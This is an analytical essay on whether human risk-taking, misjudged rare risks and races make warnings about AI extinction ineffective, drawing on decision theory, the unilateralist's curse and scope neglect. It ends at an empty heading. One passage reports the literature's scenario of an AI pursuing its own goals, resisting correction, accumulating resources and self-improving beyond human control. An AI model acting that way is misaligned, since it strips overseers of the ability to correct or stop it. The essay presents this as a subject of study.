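# Do human risk-taking and failures of collective action make warnings about AI ineffective?

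## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some people argue that humans are by nature risk-takers and explorers, so societies are unlikely to hold back from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) even when credible people warn that it could end humanity. The argument is more about human behaviour than about machines, so people can accept or reject it regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

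Laid out in full, it has four premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

1. Humans tend to take risks and to explore.
2. The tendency survives a credible warning. People who hear that a step may be fatal, and believe it, still tend to take the step.
3. The tendency carries over from individuals to the companies and states they run.
4. So warnings of an AI catastrophe will not produce enough restraint.

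The first premise is not enough by itself. A keen mountaineer may still turn back when a guide reports a danger of avalanches, so the argument also needs the second premise, that people still want to take risks when they know the danger. The third premise is a bigger step than it looks, because companies have boards, lawyers and insurers, and states have courts and elections, all of which can limit risk-taking. It assumes either that daring people tend to get the jobs where the decisions are made, or that institutions act on their members' appetite for risk without restraining it much. The fourth premise follows only if nothing else, such as fear of lawsuits or angry voters, restrains these institutions when warnings fail.

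Two expressions in the argument, "enough" and "by nature", each have a strong and a weak reading. "Enough" could mean that risk-taking makes restraint harder or that it makes warnings futile, and only the second reading gives people a reason to stop issuing warnings. "By nature" could mean that the tendency to take risks is inborn, in which case better information will not remove it, or that it is a habit of certain industries or periods, which could change.

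Popular versions of the claim are looser. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, agreed with the letter's intention but predicted that it would fail. The essay says the physicists behind the atomic bomb knew how dangerous it was, but "did it anyway", and that AI companies also accept the risks as real and carry on. That is close to the second and third premises. But the essay blames arrogance and money, and someone who takes a risk for money may be timid by temperament.

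### What the warnings assert

The best-known warning is the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence, which asks the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other large-scale dangers. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

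The signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and the sentence contains no probability or date. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further and called for guardrails, new institutions and the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Whether the warning worked therefore depends on which request is being judged. A government could meet the signatories' request by giving the risk money and attention, without delaying any AI system.

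Others have issued more detailed warnings. *The Problem* (2024), by research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The warnings have continued since. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

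*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sorts scenarios for existential catastrophe into two groups. In the first, people cause the disaster with AI's help, by accident or on purpose, for instance by designing a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. In the second, which is more prominent in the literature, an AI system pursues goals of its own. The argument for the second is roughly that developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, and that whatever goal the system ends up with, it can pursue that goal better if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it may soon become more capable than the people trying to correct it.

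The end point of that process is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Those tasks include persuasion and planning, so people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could switch it off later.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a tyranny that nobody can end. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. The 2023 signatories wrote only of extinction, so the choice of definition hardly matters for their statement.

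### Risk-averse, risk-seeking and exploring

"Risk-taker" is an everyday word, and the argument leans on it heavily. The technical terms are narrower. Suppose someone offers a choice between $50 for certain and the toss of a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. To find the average payoff of the toss, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

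The two options are worth the same on average and differ only in risk. A person who prefers the sure $50 is risk-averse. A person who prefers the toss is risk-seeking, and one who doesn't care either way is risk-neutral.

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984), the standard source for these definitions, also applies them when the sure amount differs from the toss's average payout. Turning down a sure $60 for the same toss is risk-seeking too, since the gambler gives up $10 on average to gamble. Taking a sure $40 over the toss is risk-averse.

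If the sure sum drops to $30, the toss is worth $20 more on average, and even a fairly cautious person might take it. So people can go ahead with something dangerous without being risk-seeking. To show that they are risk-seeking, one would have to know what they thought they could gain and lose, and how likely they thought each outcome was. For AI, there are no agreed figures for any of these. It isn't even clear that everyone's death can be measured on the same scale as a gain in income or health, and without a common scale no one can calculate an average.

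This is one reason why the argument about human nature usually relies on a wider idea of risk-taking. Mata, Frey and colleagues write in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that economists mostly use "risk preference" to mean a leaning towards options whose returns vary more, which is the coin-toss sense. Psychologists use it to mean a readiness to do things that are rewarding but could end in loss, such as drug use and crime, neither of which has a known average payoff. A risk-taking disposition, in the wide sense that the first premise requires, is a lasting tendency to accept danger for gain, status or novelty. Whether people are also risk-seeking in the strict sense is a separate question for experiments.

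Exploration, by contrast, means trying the unknown for what may be found there instead of relying on what already works. The geneticist Svante Pääbo gives an example in EMBL's *Exploring humanity’s shared history through paleogenetics* (2026): Neanderthals did not cross water unless they could see land on the other side, and modern humans did. Exploring is often dangerous, but danger and discovery don't always occur together. A roulette player takes risks at known odds and discovers nothing, while a chemist who tests new compounds behind a good fume hood discovers a lot at little risk. The first premise therefore combines two traits, and a person might have plenty of one and little of the other. If curiosity drives AI research, safer ways of satisfying it might be enough to redirect the research, but they would not work on people who enjoy the danger.

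### Four steps at which a warning can fail

For a warning to be effective, people must hear it, believe it and come to want something done, and then somebody must do enough to lower the risk. A warning can fail at any of these four steps.

The simplest failure is at the first step, where the warning never reaches the people who matter or nobody dares to voice it. The organisers of the 2023 Statement had this problem in mind when they wrote in its preamble that it can be hard to speak up about the most severe risks of AI, and that they hoped to "open up discussion" (quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Judged by that aim alone, the Statement needed only to get people talking.

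At the second step, people hear the warning but don't believe it. Some reject it outright. Others would agree with it if asked, and could repeat the probability it gives, but treat the danger as much less likely than that.

In the third step, belief should lead to a wish to act. A smoker who accepts every warning on the packet but does not want to quit has stopped at this step. This smoker has made no factual error, so a better leaflet would have nothing to correct.

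At the fourth step, people want action but too little follows. They may lack the power to get it, or may settle for a measure that doesn't reduce the danger. For example, a law that requires AI companies to publish safety reports is action, but whether it is enough depends on what people do with the reports.

The same warning can also get further with some audiences than with others. Voters might get through three steps while a minister stops at the second, or the reverse. This complicates the third premise, because the people who accept a danger may not be the people who decide what to do about it.

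### Where each explanation places the failure

A taste for risk is only one possible reason a warning might not lead to restraint. There are three other main explanations, and in each the failure occurs at a different point.

| Explanation | Where the warning fails | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for risk | Wish for action: people believe the warning and want to go ahead anyway | The appetite itself, or rules strong enough to hold back those who have it |
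| Misjudged risk | Belief: people take the danger for much smaller than it is | How people perceive the danger |
| A race | Action: people want to hold back but lose out if they do so alone | What rivals do, probably through a binding agreement |
| A reasoned choice to go ahead | Belief or wish for action, with no mistake at either | The evidence of danger, or the size of the benefits |

*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) offers a simple version of the second explanation. Wiggins imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. People react far less strongly to comparable estimates for AI, which he attributes to the way feelings shape their sense of risk. If he is right about the power stations, people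 are capable of caution but fail to apply it to AI.

The race is a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting one way although all would be better off if nobody did. An engineer in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reasons this way. She thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but if she stays away from OpenAI, it will go ahead without her, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would carry on. The job also pays very well. A race may also do damage before the fourth step because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, competitive pressure gives companies a motive to play down the risks.

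If the last explanation is correct, it is a little odd to speak of failure. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. If Ball is right, people who ignore the story are behaving sensibly. Others might accept that the danger is real and still judge the benefits worth the risk.

A little arithmetic separates the four. Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe, *G* for the gain if all goes well and *L* for the loss if it doesn't, and suppose for the moment that *G* and *L* do fit on one scale. Compared with holding back, going ahead is worth on average

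(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

With *p* at 10%, as in Wiggins's example, this sum is positive only if the gain is more than a ninth of the loss. The reasoned chooser goes ahead because she thinks the gain is that large, or because she has grounds for a much lower *p*. Someone who misjudges the risk treats 10% as, say, 0.1%, so a gain of about a thousandth of the loss looks sufficient. The racer may find the sum negative and wish that everyone would stop, but if he stops alone, *p* barely changes and he gives up his own share of *G*. Only the risk-seeker has the right *p*, faces no rival, finds the sum negative and still goes ahead, because he prefers the gamble.

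All four cases look the same from outside, because in each one people heard the warning and still built what it warned about. Failure to act on a warning is therefore, on its own, poor evidence for any one of the four.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar-sounding argument that leads to a very different conclusion, the Argument from Human Frailty. They reconstruct it from critics of the extinction warnings in the popular media. They use "frailties" to mean the limits people have simply because they are human. These can be physical, such as limited speed, mental, such as bias and forgetfulness, or moral, such as selfishness and recklessness. Groups also have frailties of their own.

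The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. Since there are good reasons to reduce them anyway, the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Both arguments appeal to human recklessness but draw different conclusions from it. The critics whom Swoboda and colleagues have in mind think regulation and better design can largely contain human frailty, so they conclude that the world can worry less about superintelligence. People who say that humans are born risk-takers think the trait will defeat attempts to contain it. They conclude that warnings about AI are ineffective, which leaves open how much anyone should worry. Many of them also consider risk-taking a human strength rather than a frailty.

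The two lines of thought come closest when Swoboda and colleagues raise the objection that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough to manage the danger. In response to the argument that humanity can simply choose not to build a dangerous superintelligence, they write that this choice depends on people recognising the danger in time and then cooperating to prevent anyone from building it. The claim about risk-taking adds the condition that people must also want to stop.

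Another of their objections applies equally to the risk-taking claim. A defender of the frailty argument can call every counterexample one more case of frailty, but then all technological harm comes from frailty by definition and the argument becomes uninformative. Someone could similarly treat every dangerous technology ever built as proof that humans are risk-takers. To avoid this, the claim has to lead to a prediction that its rivals do not. For example, people would have to go ahead quite often even when they understand the danger, have no competitor to fear and do not expect the benefits to outweigh it.

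## The argument that humans are risk-takers and explorers

People usually make this argument in a line or two, so anyone who wants its strongest form has to assemble it from scattered remarks. Several of these remarks are not about AI, and most of the speakers hold only part of the argument.

The claim that humans are explorers draws on research on early human migration. In National Geographic's *Restless Genes*, Pääbo says that modern humans "push into new territory even when we have resources where we are". Neanderthals lived for hundreds of thousands of years without spreading around the world, whereas modern humans did so in about 50,000. He sees "a kind of madness" in this, because people who sailed out into the ocean had no idea what was on the other side. If he is right, they took a great risk without hunger or rivals forcing them to.

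Most people never went on such voyages, but even cautious people can support the few who do. In the same article, the astronaut Michael Barratt says that a society first develops a ship or a rocket and then finds people passionate enough to ride it. Everyone else, he says, is curious enough to help pay for the trip and cheer when the voyagers come home.

The settlement of the Pacific also gives a reason for doubt. People reached the Solomon Islands roughly 40,000 years ago and stopped there for more than 30,000 years, because beyond that point sailors could go weeks without sighting land. Then newcomers from Asia arrived with large sailing canoes. "They brought a better boat," says Ana Duggan, who studies the migration. The gene variants that some researchers link to restlessness were rarer among the newcomers. Whatever urge to explore the islanders had, they went no further until they had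 better boats.

Exploration also differs from AI in that when explorers drowned, only their own crew died with them, and other people could try again. A species can do well out of gambles like that, but its success is little evidence of how it would fare in a gamble that might leave no survivors.

### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. At a hearing about his security clearance in April 1954, he said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only once it works (transcript in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

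Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 an advisory committee he chaired had unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called its very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". The government went ahead, and by early 1951 physicists had a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that the committee's later reports never mentioned the moral objections. He said he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew in 1951.

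This is probably the best evidence for the argument's second premise, that the urge to go ahead survives a credible warning. The people who gave the warning later dropped it, though nobody had shown them that the bomb was less dangerous than they thought. But Oppenheimer's accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make his opposition sound conditional. He had also come to believe that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing the weapon, which is a reason other than curiosity to build it.

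Six decades later Geoffrey Hinton used almost the same phrase about AI. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in which Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

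However, Hinton was thinking of political oppression, and he did not expect AI to reach its goal before 2070. He became more cautious as the danger seemed to get closer. By July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he was warning that AI was developing too fast without adequate regulation, and he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%. His case shows that curiosity can outweigh a distant harm, but not that it outweighs a near one. He still partly supports the argument's conclusion, saying in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that it is "far too late" to stop AI.

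Others have predicted outright that people will build dangerous AI, but they rarely give daring as the reason. The mathematician I. J. Good once thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine. According to the New Statesman (2023), he wrote of himself in the third person in 1998 that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." His stated reason was international competition, and the lemming image suggests people following one another rather than seeking adventure. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote that if nobody could guarantee that superior artificial intellects would be harmless, people would probably create them anyway. He expected commerce and government to find them irresistible.

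*Human Nature, ASI alignment and Extinction*, a short forum post, bases its biological argument on people's inborn tendency to look after themselves and their close relatives instead of the species. This tendency is selfishness rather than risk-taking, and it could make a person very cautious.

### How a few people could decide for everyone

Even if most people are cautious, a few daring ones may be enough if they are the ones who decide. One way this could happen is self-selection. Suppose that 5% of the people able to start an AI company are unusually bold, and that each of them is ten times as likely to do so as anyone else. The bold share of founders is then

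(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%

Bold people make up one in 20 of the population but about one in three of the founders. National Geographic reports a similar pattern in Australia's cane toads. The toads at the front of the invasion have legs 10% longer than their ancestors had in the 1930s, because restless, long-legged toads reach the front and breed with each other there.

Sam Altman's account of 2014 fits this argument. He told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that people "were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level. Anyone who joined him had to be willing to look foolish, but people who accept a risk to their reputations may still be unwilling to risk their lives.

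Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, describe a different filter in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They write that the people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", which left the job to people who had convinced themselves that everything would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares had spoken to many of these founders beforehand, but they are not neutral witnesses, since they were the ones giving the warnings. The filter they describe selects for optimism, and they say explicitly that the people in charge of AI are not especially reckless.

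Warnings may also attract people to building AI, because anyone who says AI could end humanity is also saying it could be enormously powerful, and some listeners will be more interested in the power. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, gives several examples. Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. The reporter also regularly meets employees of top AI companies who say Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he wrote to teach his ideas about reasoning, inspired their choice of career.

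If such cases are typical, warnings can be worse than useless. But introducing someone to an investor is not a warning, and OpenAI might have existed without Yudkowsky. Shortly before he co-founded it, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Someone who believes that might start a company because they hope to make the technology safer, not because they love danger. Another warning is also unlikely to attract many new builders today. In 2014 few people took AGI seriously, so a warning was good publicity for it, but AI products now provide that publicity.

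When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic or daring of them can also end up deciding for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) also starts from the winner's curse in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

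One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model, *N* actors each estimate the value of a step that would in fact do harm. Their estimates contain random errors, and each actor goes ahead if the step looks beneficial. If *p* is the chance that any one actor makes this mistake, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

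1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Take 20 actors, each of whom has only a 5% chance of going ahead:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

Each actor is 95% likely to hold back, but there is a 64% chance that somebody won't. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one does, at 1% each | Chance that at least one does, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
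| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The same calculation applies to a single actor who faces the decision 20 times, if the decisions are independent. A society that has to resist a temptation every year can therefore eventually give in, even if it is very cautious each time.

The unilateralist's curse supports the argument less than it seems to, because it doesn't require anyone to be daring. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, all the actors want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A group of careful people can therefore produce a result that looks reckless. Daring would make things worse by raising the chance that each actor goes ahead. With 20 independent actors, increasing that chance from 1% to 5% raises the chance that at least one does from 18% to 64%.

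Careful actors can also correct for the curse. Someone who favours a step that all the others have declined can treat their refusal as evidence against it and demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error. For four actors, the threshold rises to the typical error itself. A daring actor may see no reason to set the threshold that high.

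*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold back people who want to act alone. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, including the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone mavericks have often brought progress. But one reader replied that earlier inventors mostly affected when something arrived, whereas an invention now might "end the whole game". If so, a habit of defiance that has served people well could lead to a failure they have no chance to learn from.

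### Whether the sum fits AI

The figure of 64% assumes that the 20 actors decide independently. AI developers hear the same warnings, hire from the same pool of people and watch each other closely. Suppose that the mood in the industry is permissive one time in ten, that each developer then has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that otherwise nobody does. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is now

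0.1 × (1 − 0.5^20) ≈ 0.10

That is 10% instead of 64%. If developers share a mood, a warning that changes it can restrain all of them at once.

AI companies also take each other into account. In October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model "before Stability or someone else does", according to an email quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. If he was right, one company's release makes others less likely to release similar models. Under competitive pressure, it could also make them more likely to, and the simple formula accounts for neither effect.

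The formula also assumes many capable actors. Few organisations can train a frontier model, because it takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money. A developer willing to take the risk still can't do it without chips, just as the Solomon Islanders couldn't go further until they had better boats. If three actors each have a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 14%, and a government can find and inspect three large companies far more easily than 20 small ones. A country or company that controls an essential part of the supply might also be able to withhold it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is reversed when any one party can block a step, because the most pessimistic party then decides.

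This protection may not last. The model that Altman wanted to release in 2022 was meant to run on consumer hardware and roughly match the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. An ability that once needed a data centre can thus reach home computers within a few years, and more people can then misuse it. For this kind of reason, *People will try to make ASI*, an essay in dialogue form, argues that limiting companies' computing power would not be enough to stop progress, and that governments would also have to control the improvement and accumulation of hardware. If so, the arithmetic is a reason to introduce controls while there are still few actors, and warnings are one way to get governments to do that.

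### Motives that look like daring

Almost none of the people quoted in support of the argument say they enjoy the danger. Oppenheimer and Hinton talked about the appeal of discovery. Nothing in their remarks suggests that they were risk-seeking in the strict sense, and most curious people would presumably be glad to make the same discovery safely.

Elon Musk comes closer to fitting the argument. Before he started an AI company of his own, he called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him saying in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he built it or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He also said that even if it turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", which is in the spirit of exploration. But he thought that AI would most likely be good, and he did not believe he could prevent it. A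 person can accept a risk that he feels unable to change without preferring to run it. Musk's wish to take part also shows some ambition.

Dario Amodei's attitude may seem even bolder. He has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and in the same interview he drew the optimistic conclusion that there was a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. They attribute the difference mainly to optimism and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. They also suspect that some executives who talk calmly about extinction don't quite believe what they say. Such executives would be failing at belief, the second of the four steps, and a warning that made the danger feel real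 might stop them. Amodei may also think the benefits are worth the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of habit that could be mistaken for recklessness. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted a high death rate, although they had studied safety extensively. Their record was good by the standards of medicine at the time, and they had probably come to see each death as unavoidable bad luck. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate fell to about a hundredth of what it had been.

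## The argument that people misjudge rare catastrophes

The anaesthetists put up with a danger they did not enjoy. The main psychological alternative to the risk-taking argument is similarly that people fail to act on catastrophes because they don't perceive the gamble, not because they like it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) points out that even reckless scientists and greedy companies need a world in which to pursue their goals, and concludes that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake".

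### The commons and the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, developed this idea into a theory of why societies neglect rare disasters. He contrasts these disasters with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. On a fishing ground, for example, each boat keeps its extra catch, while everyone shares the loss of fish.

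Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, says that societies can overcome such problems if they learn from experience to act together. For example, as fish become scarcer and more expensive over the years, people have both a reason to agree on quotas and time to do so. In a 2005 review of two books on disaster, he listed cases where people did act together, including the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

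Rare catastrophes may come with no signal that things are getting worse. The 2005 review describes them as sudden, annihilating events that leave little or no chance to respond. Wiener calls the neglect of such risks the "tragedy of the uncommons" and attributes it to unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

He also argues that the best reason to act in advance is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. A shopkeeper doesn't know how many thefts to expect next year, but she can buy a better lock after the first one, whereas no one could respond after an extinction. This argument applies less strongly to AI if smaller accidents come first and people draw the right lesson from them.

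### Unavailability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when the reverse was true. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' selective coverage.

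People can't recall any examples of human extinction, so this shortcut should make them underestimate the risk. Research on flood plains suggests that living through smaller disasters doesn't necessarily correct the error. People who live there tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and many refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. Dams and levees can make this worse. Because they prevent the regular small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises.

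If people think about AI in the same way, they might judge the worst possible failure by the worst one so far. They would then find a long series of minor chatbot mistakes reassuring, although such mistakes are little evidence of what a far more capable system could do.

### Mass numbing

The second mechanism concerns the size of a disaster rather than its probability. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), which Yudkowsky recounts. They told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds that the birds mistook for water, then asked how large a tax increase people would accept to pay for nets that would save them. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000.

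| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

The average offer rose by only 10% when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, an effect psychologists call scope neglect. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their offer reflects how they feel about that picture, which is the same in all three versions. They might also be paying for the good feeling of having helped, or offering whatever they are willing to spend on the environment in general.

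This happens with human lives as well as birds. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, raising the stated risk of death by a factor of 600 increased what people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another experiment varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

These surveys involved hypothetical payments, and each group in the bird study saw only one number. Someone who saw all three might well have offered more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Still, people usually hear about AI risk in the same way, as one large number with nothing to compare it to.

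Numbing also doesn't fit neatly under "misjudged risk". Nothing suggests that the people in the bird study disbelieved the figure of 200,000, yet they wanted to do hardly anything more about it, so the failure came at the third step, the wish for action. A taste for risk would also stop a warning at that step, but numbed people don't find the danger attractive; they feel about the same whether it threatens a city or a continent.

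Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks* imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, so moderately priced precautions would be worth buying even though most years would have no tsunami. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same reasoning to public debate, arguing that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A danger that is a thousand times worse should get attention at about a thousandth of the probability. Price complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this.

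### Underdeterrence and reasonable neglect

Underdeterrence has more to do with penalties than with perception. Courts can make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but this stops working when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose that a company worth $1 billion runs a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage per year is

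0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The owners, however, can't lose more than the company, so their average loss is

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

A safety measure that removed the danger for $10 million a year would be worth far more to society than it cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. If the project caused extinction, nobody would be left to sue them.

The owners in this example may know the odds perfectly well. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2016), Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue more generally that neglecting rare disasters can be rational for the people who do it. The paper is about "statistical lives", meaning lives at stake in a decision when nobody knows whose they are. A dangerous junction that kills about five people every year threatens predictable lives, while a laboratory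 accident that will probably never happen, but could kill thousands, threatens unpredictable ones. The paper argues that people usually take more care over predictable lives, even when the same number is at stake on average, and that there is no ethical reason for the difference.

It gives two main reasons why people misjudge rare catastrophes. The first is that common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. For example, if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that a 50-year record contains no disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%. An analyst who estimated the probability by counting past disasters would therefore get zero more often than not. This error comes from the method rather than from emotion.

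The second reason is that people and organisations may have rational incentives to treat small risks as even smaller than they are. This is the main challenge to a purely psychological reading, because people who respond to such incentives are not misjudging the danger. Lipsitch and his co-authors call the result a market failure, which regulation or other policies may need to correct. Explaining scope neglect to the owners of the billion-dollar company would not make it profitable for them to buy the safety measure.

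Risks that look negligible to each decision-maker can add up to predictable harm. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident in a given year, each director can correctly expect to avoid one, while the government should expect about one accident a year. A regulator can learn from those accidents, but no one would be left to learn from one that ended humanity. Adding up the risks would still show how large that danger was, though experience could never confirm it.

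Voters also rarely give officials credit for preventing a disaster. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Several said that governance was highly reactive and that systems would improve only after a sizeable disaster. In early 2020 a United Nations official responsible for health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". These people evidently saw the danger, so misperception can't fully explain government inaction either, although 16 interviews are too few to show how common such views are.

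### Learning the odds from experience

People treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. When they read that something has a small probability, they tend to give it too much weight, as prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of risky choice, predicts. After some experience, they tend to give it too little. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, discusses a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same:

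0.05 × 20 = 1

At first, people prefer the sure loss. With feedback on the results, they switch to the gamble within five trials and act as if they believed that "it won't happen to me". Erev and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call this difference the description-experience gap.

Luck accounts for part of the gap. The chance of no loss in five trials is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so most people who try the gamble a few times see no harm. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from such small samples. But even people who have read the odds beforehand, and so know that a loss is possible, come to act as if it weren't.

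These people have become risk-seeking in the strict sense, but they were risk-averse five trials earlier. A lasting taste for danger can't easily explain that change, so behaviour that looks like daring can come from a run of good luck.

Yudkowsky borrows an example of such a run from the writer Nassim Taleb. An investment earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 on average each time, but the chance of 20 wins in a row is about 67%, so it will probably look reliably profitable for a while. Taleb also describes a trader who made nearly $80 million over six years without a bad quarter, then lost $300 million at once.

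AI users and developers could be in the same position. Most people's daily experience of AI is harmless, and each new model that causes no catastrophe makes the next one feel safer. This experience is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems.

### What a near-miss should change

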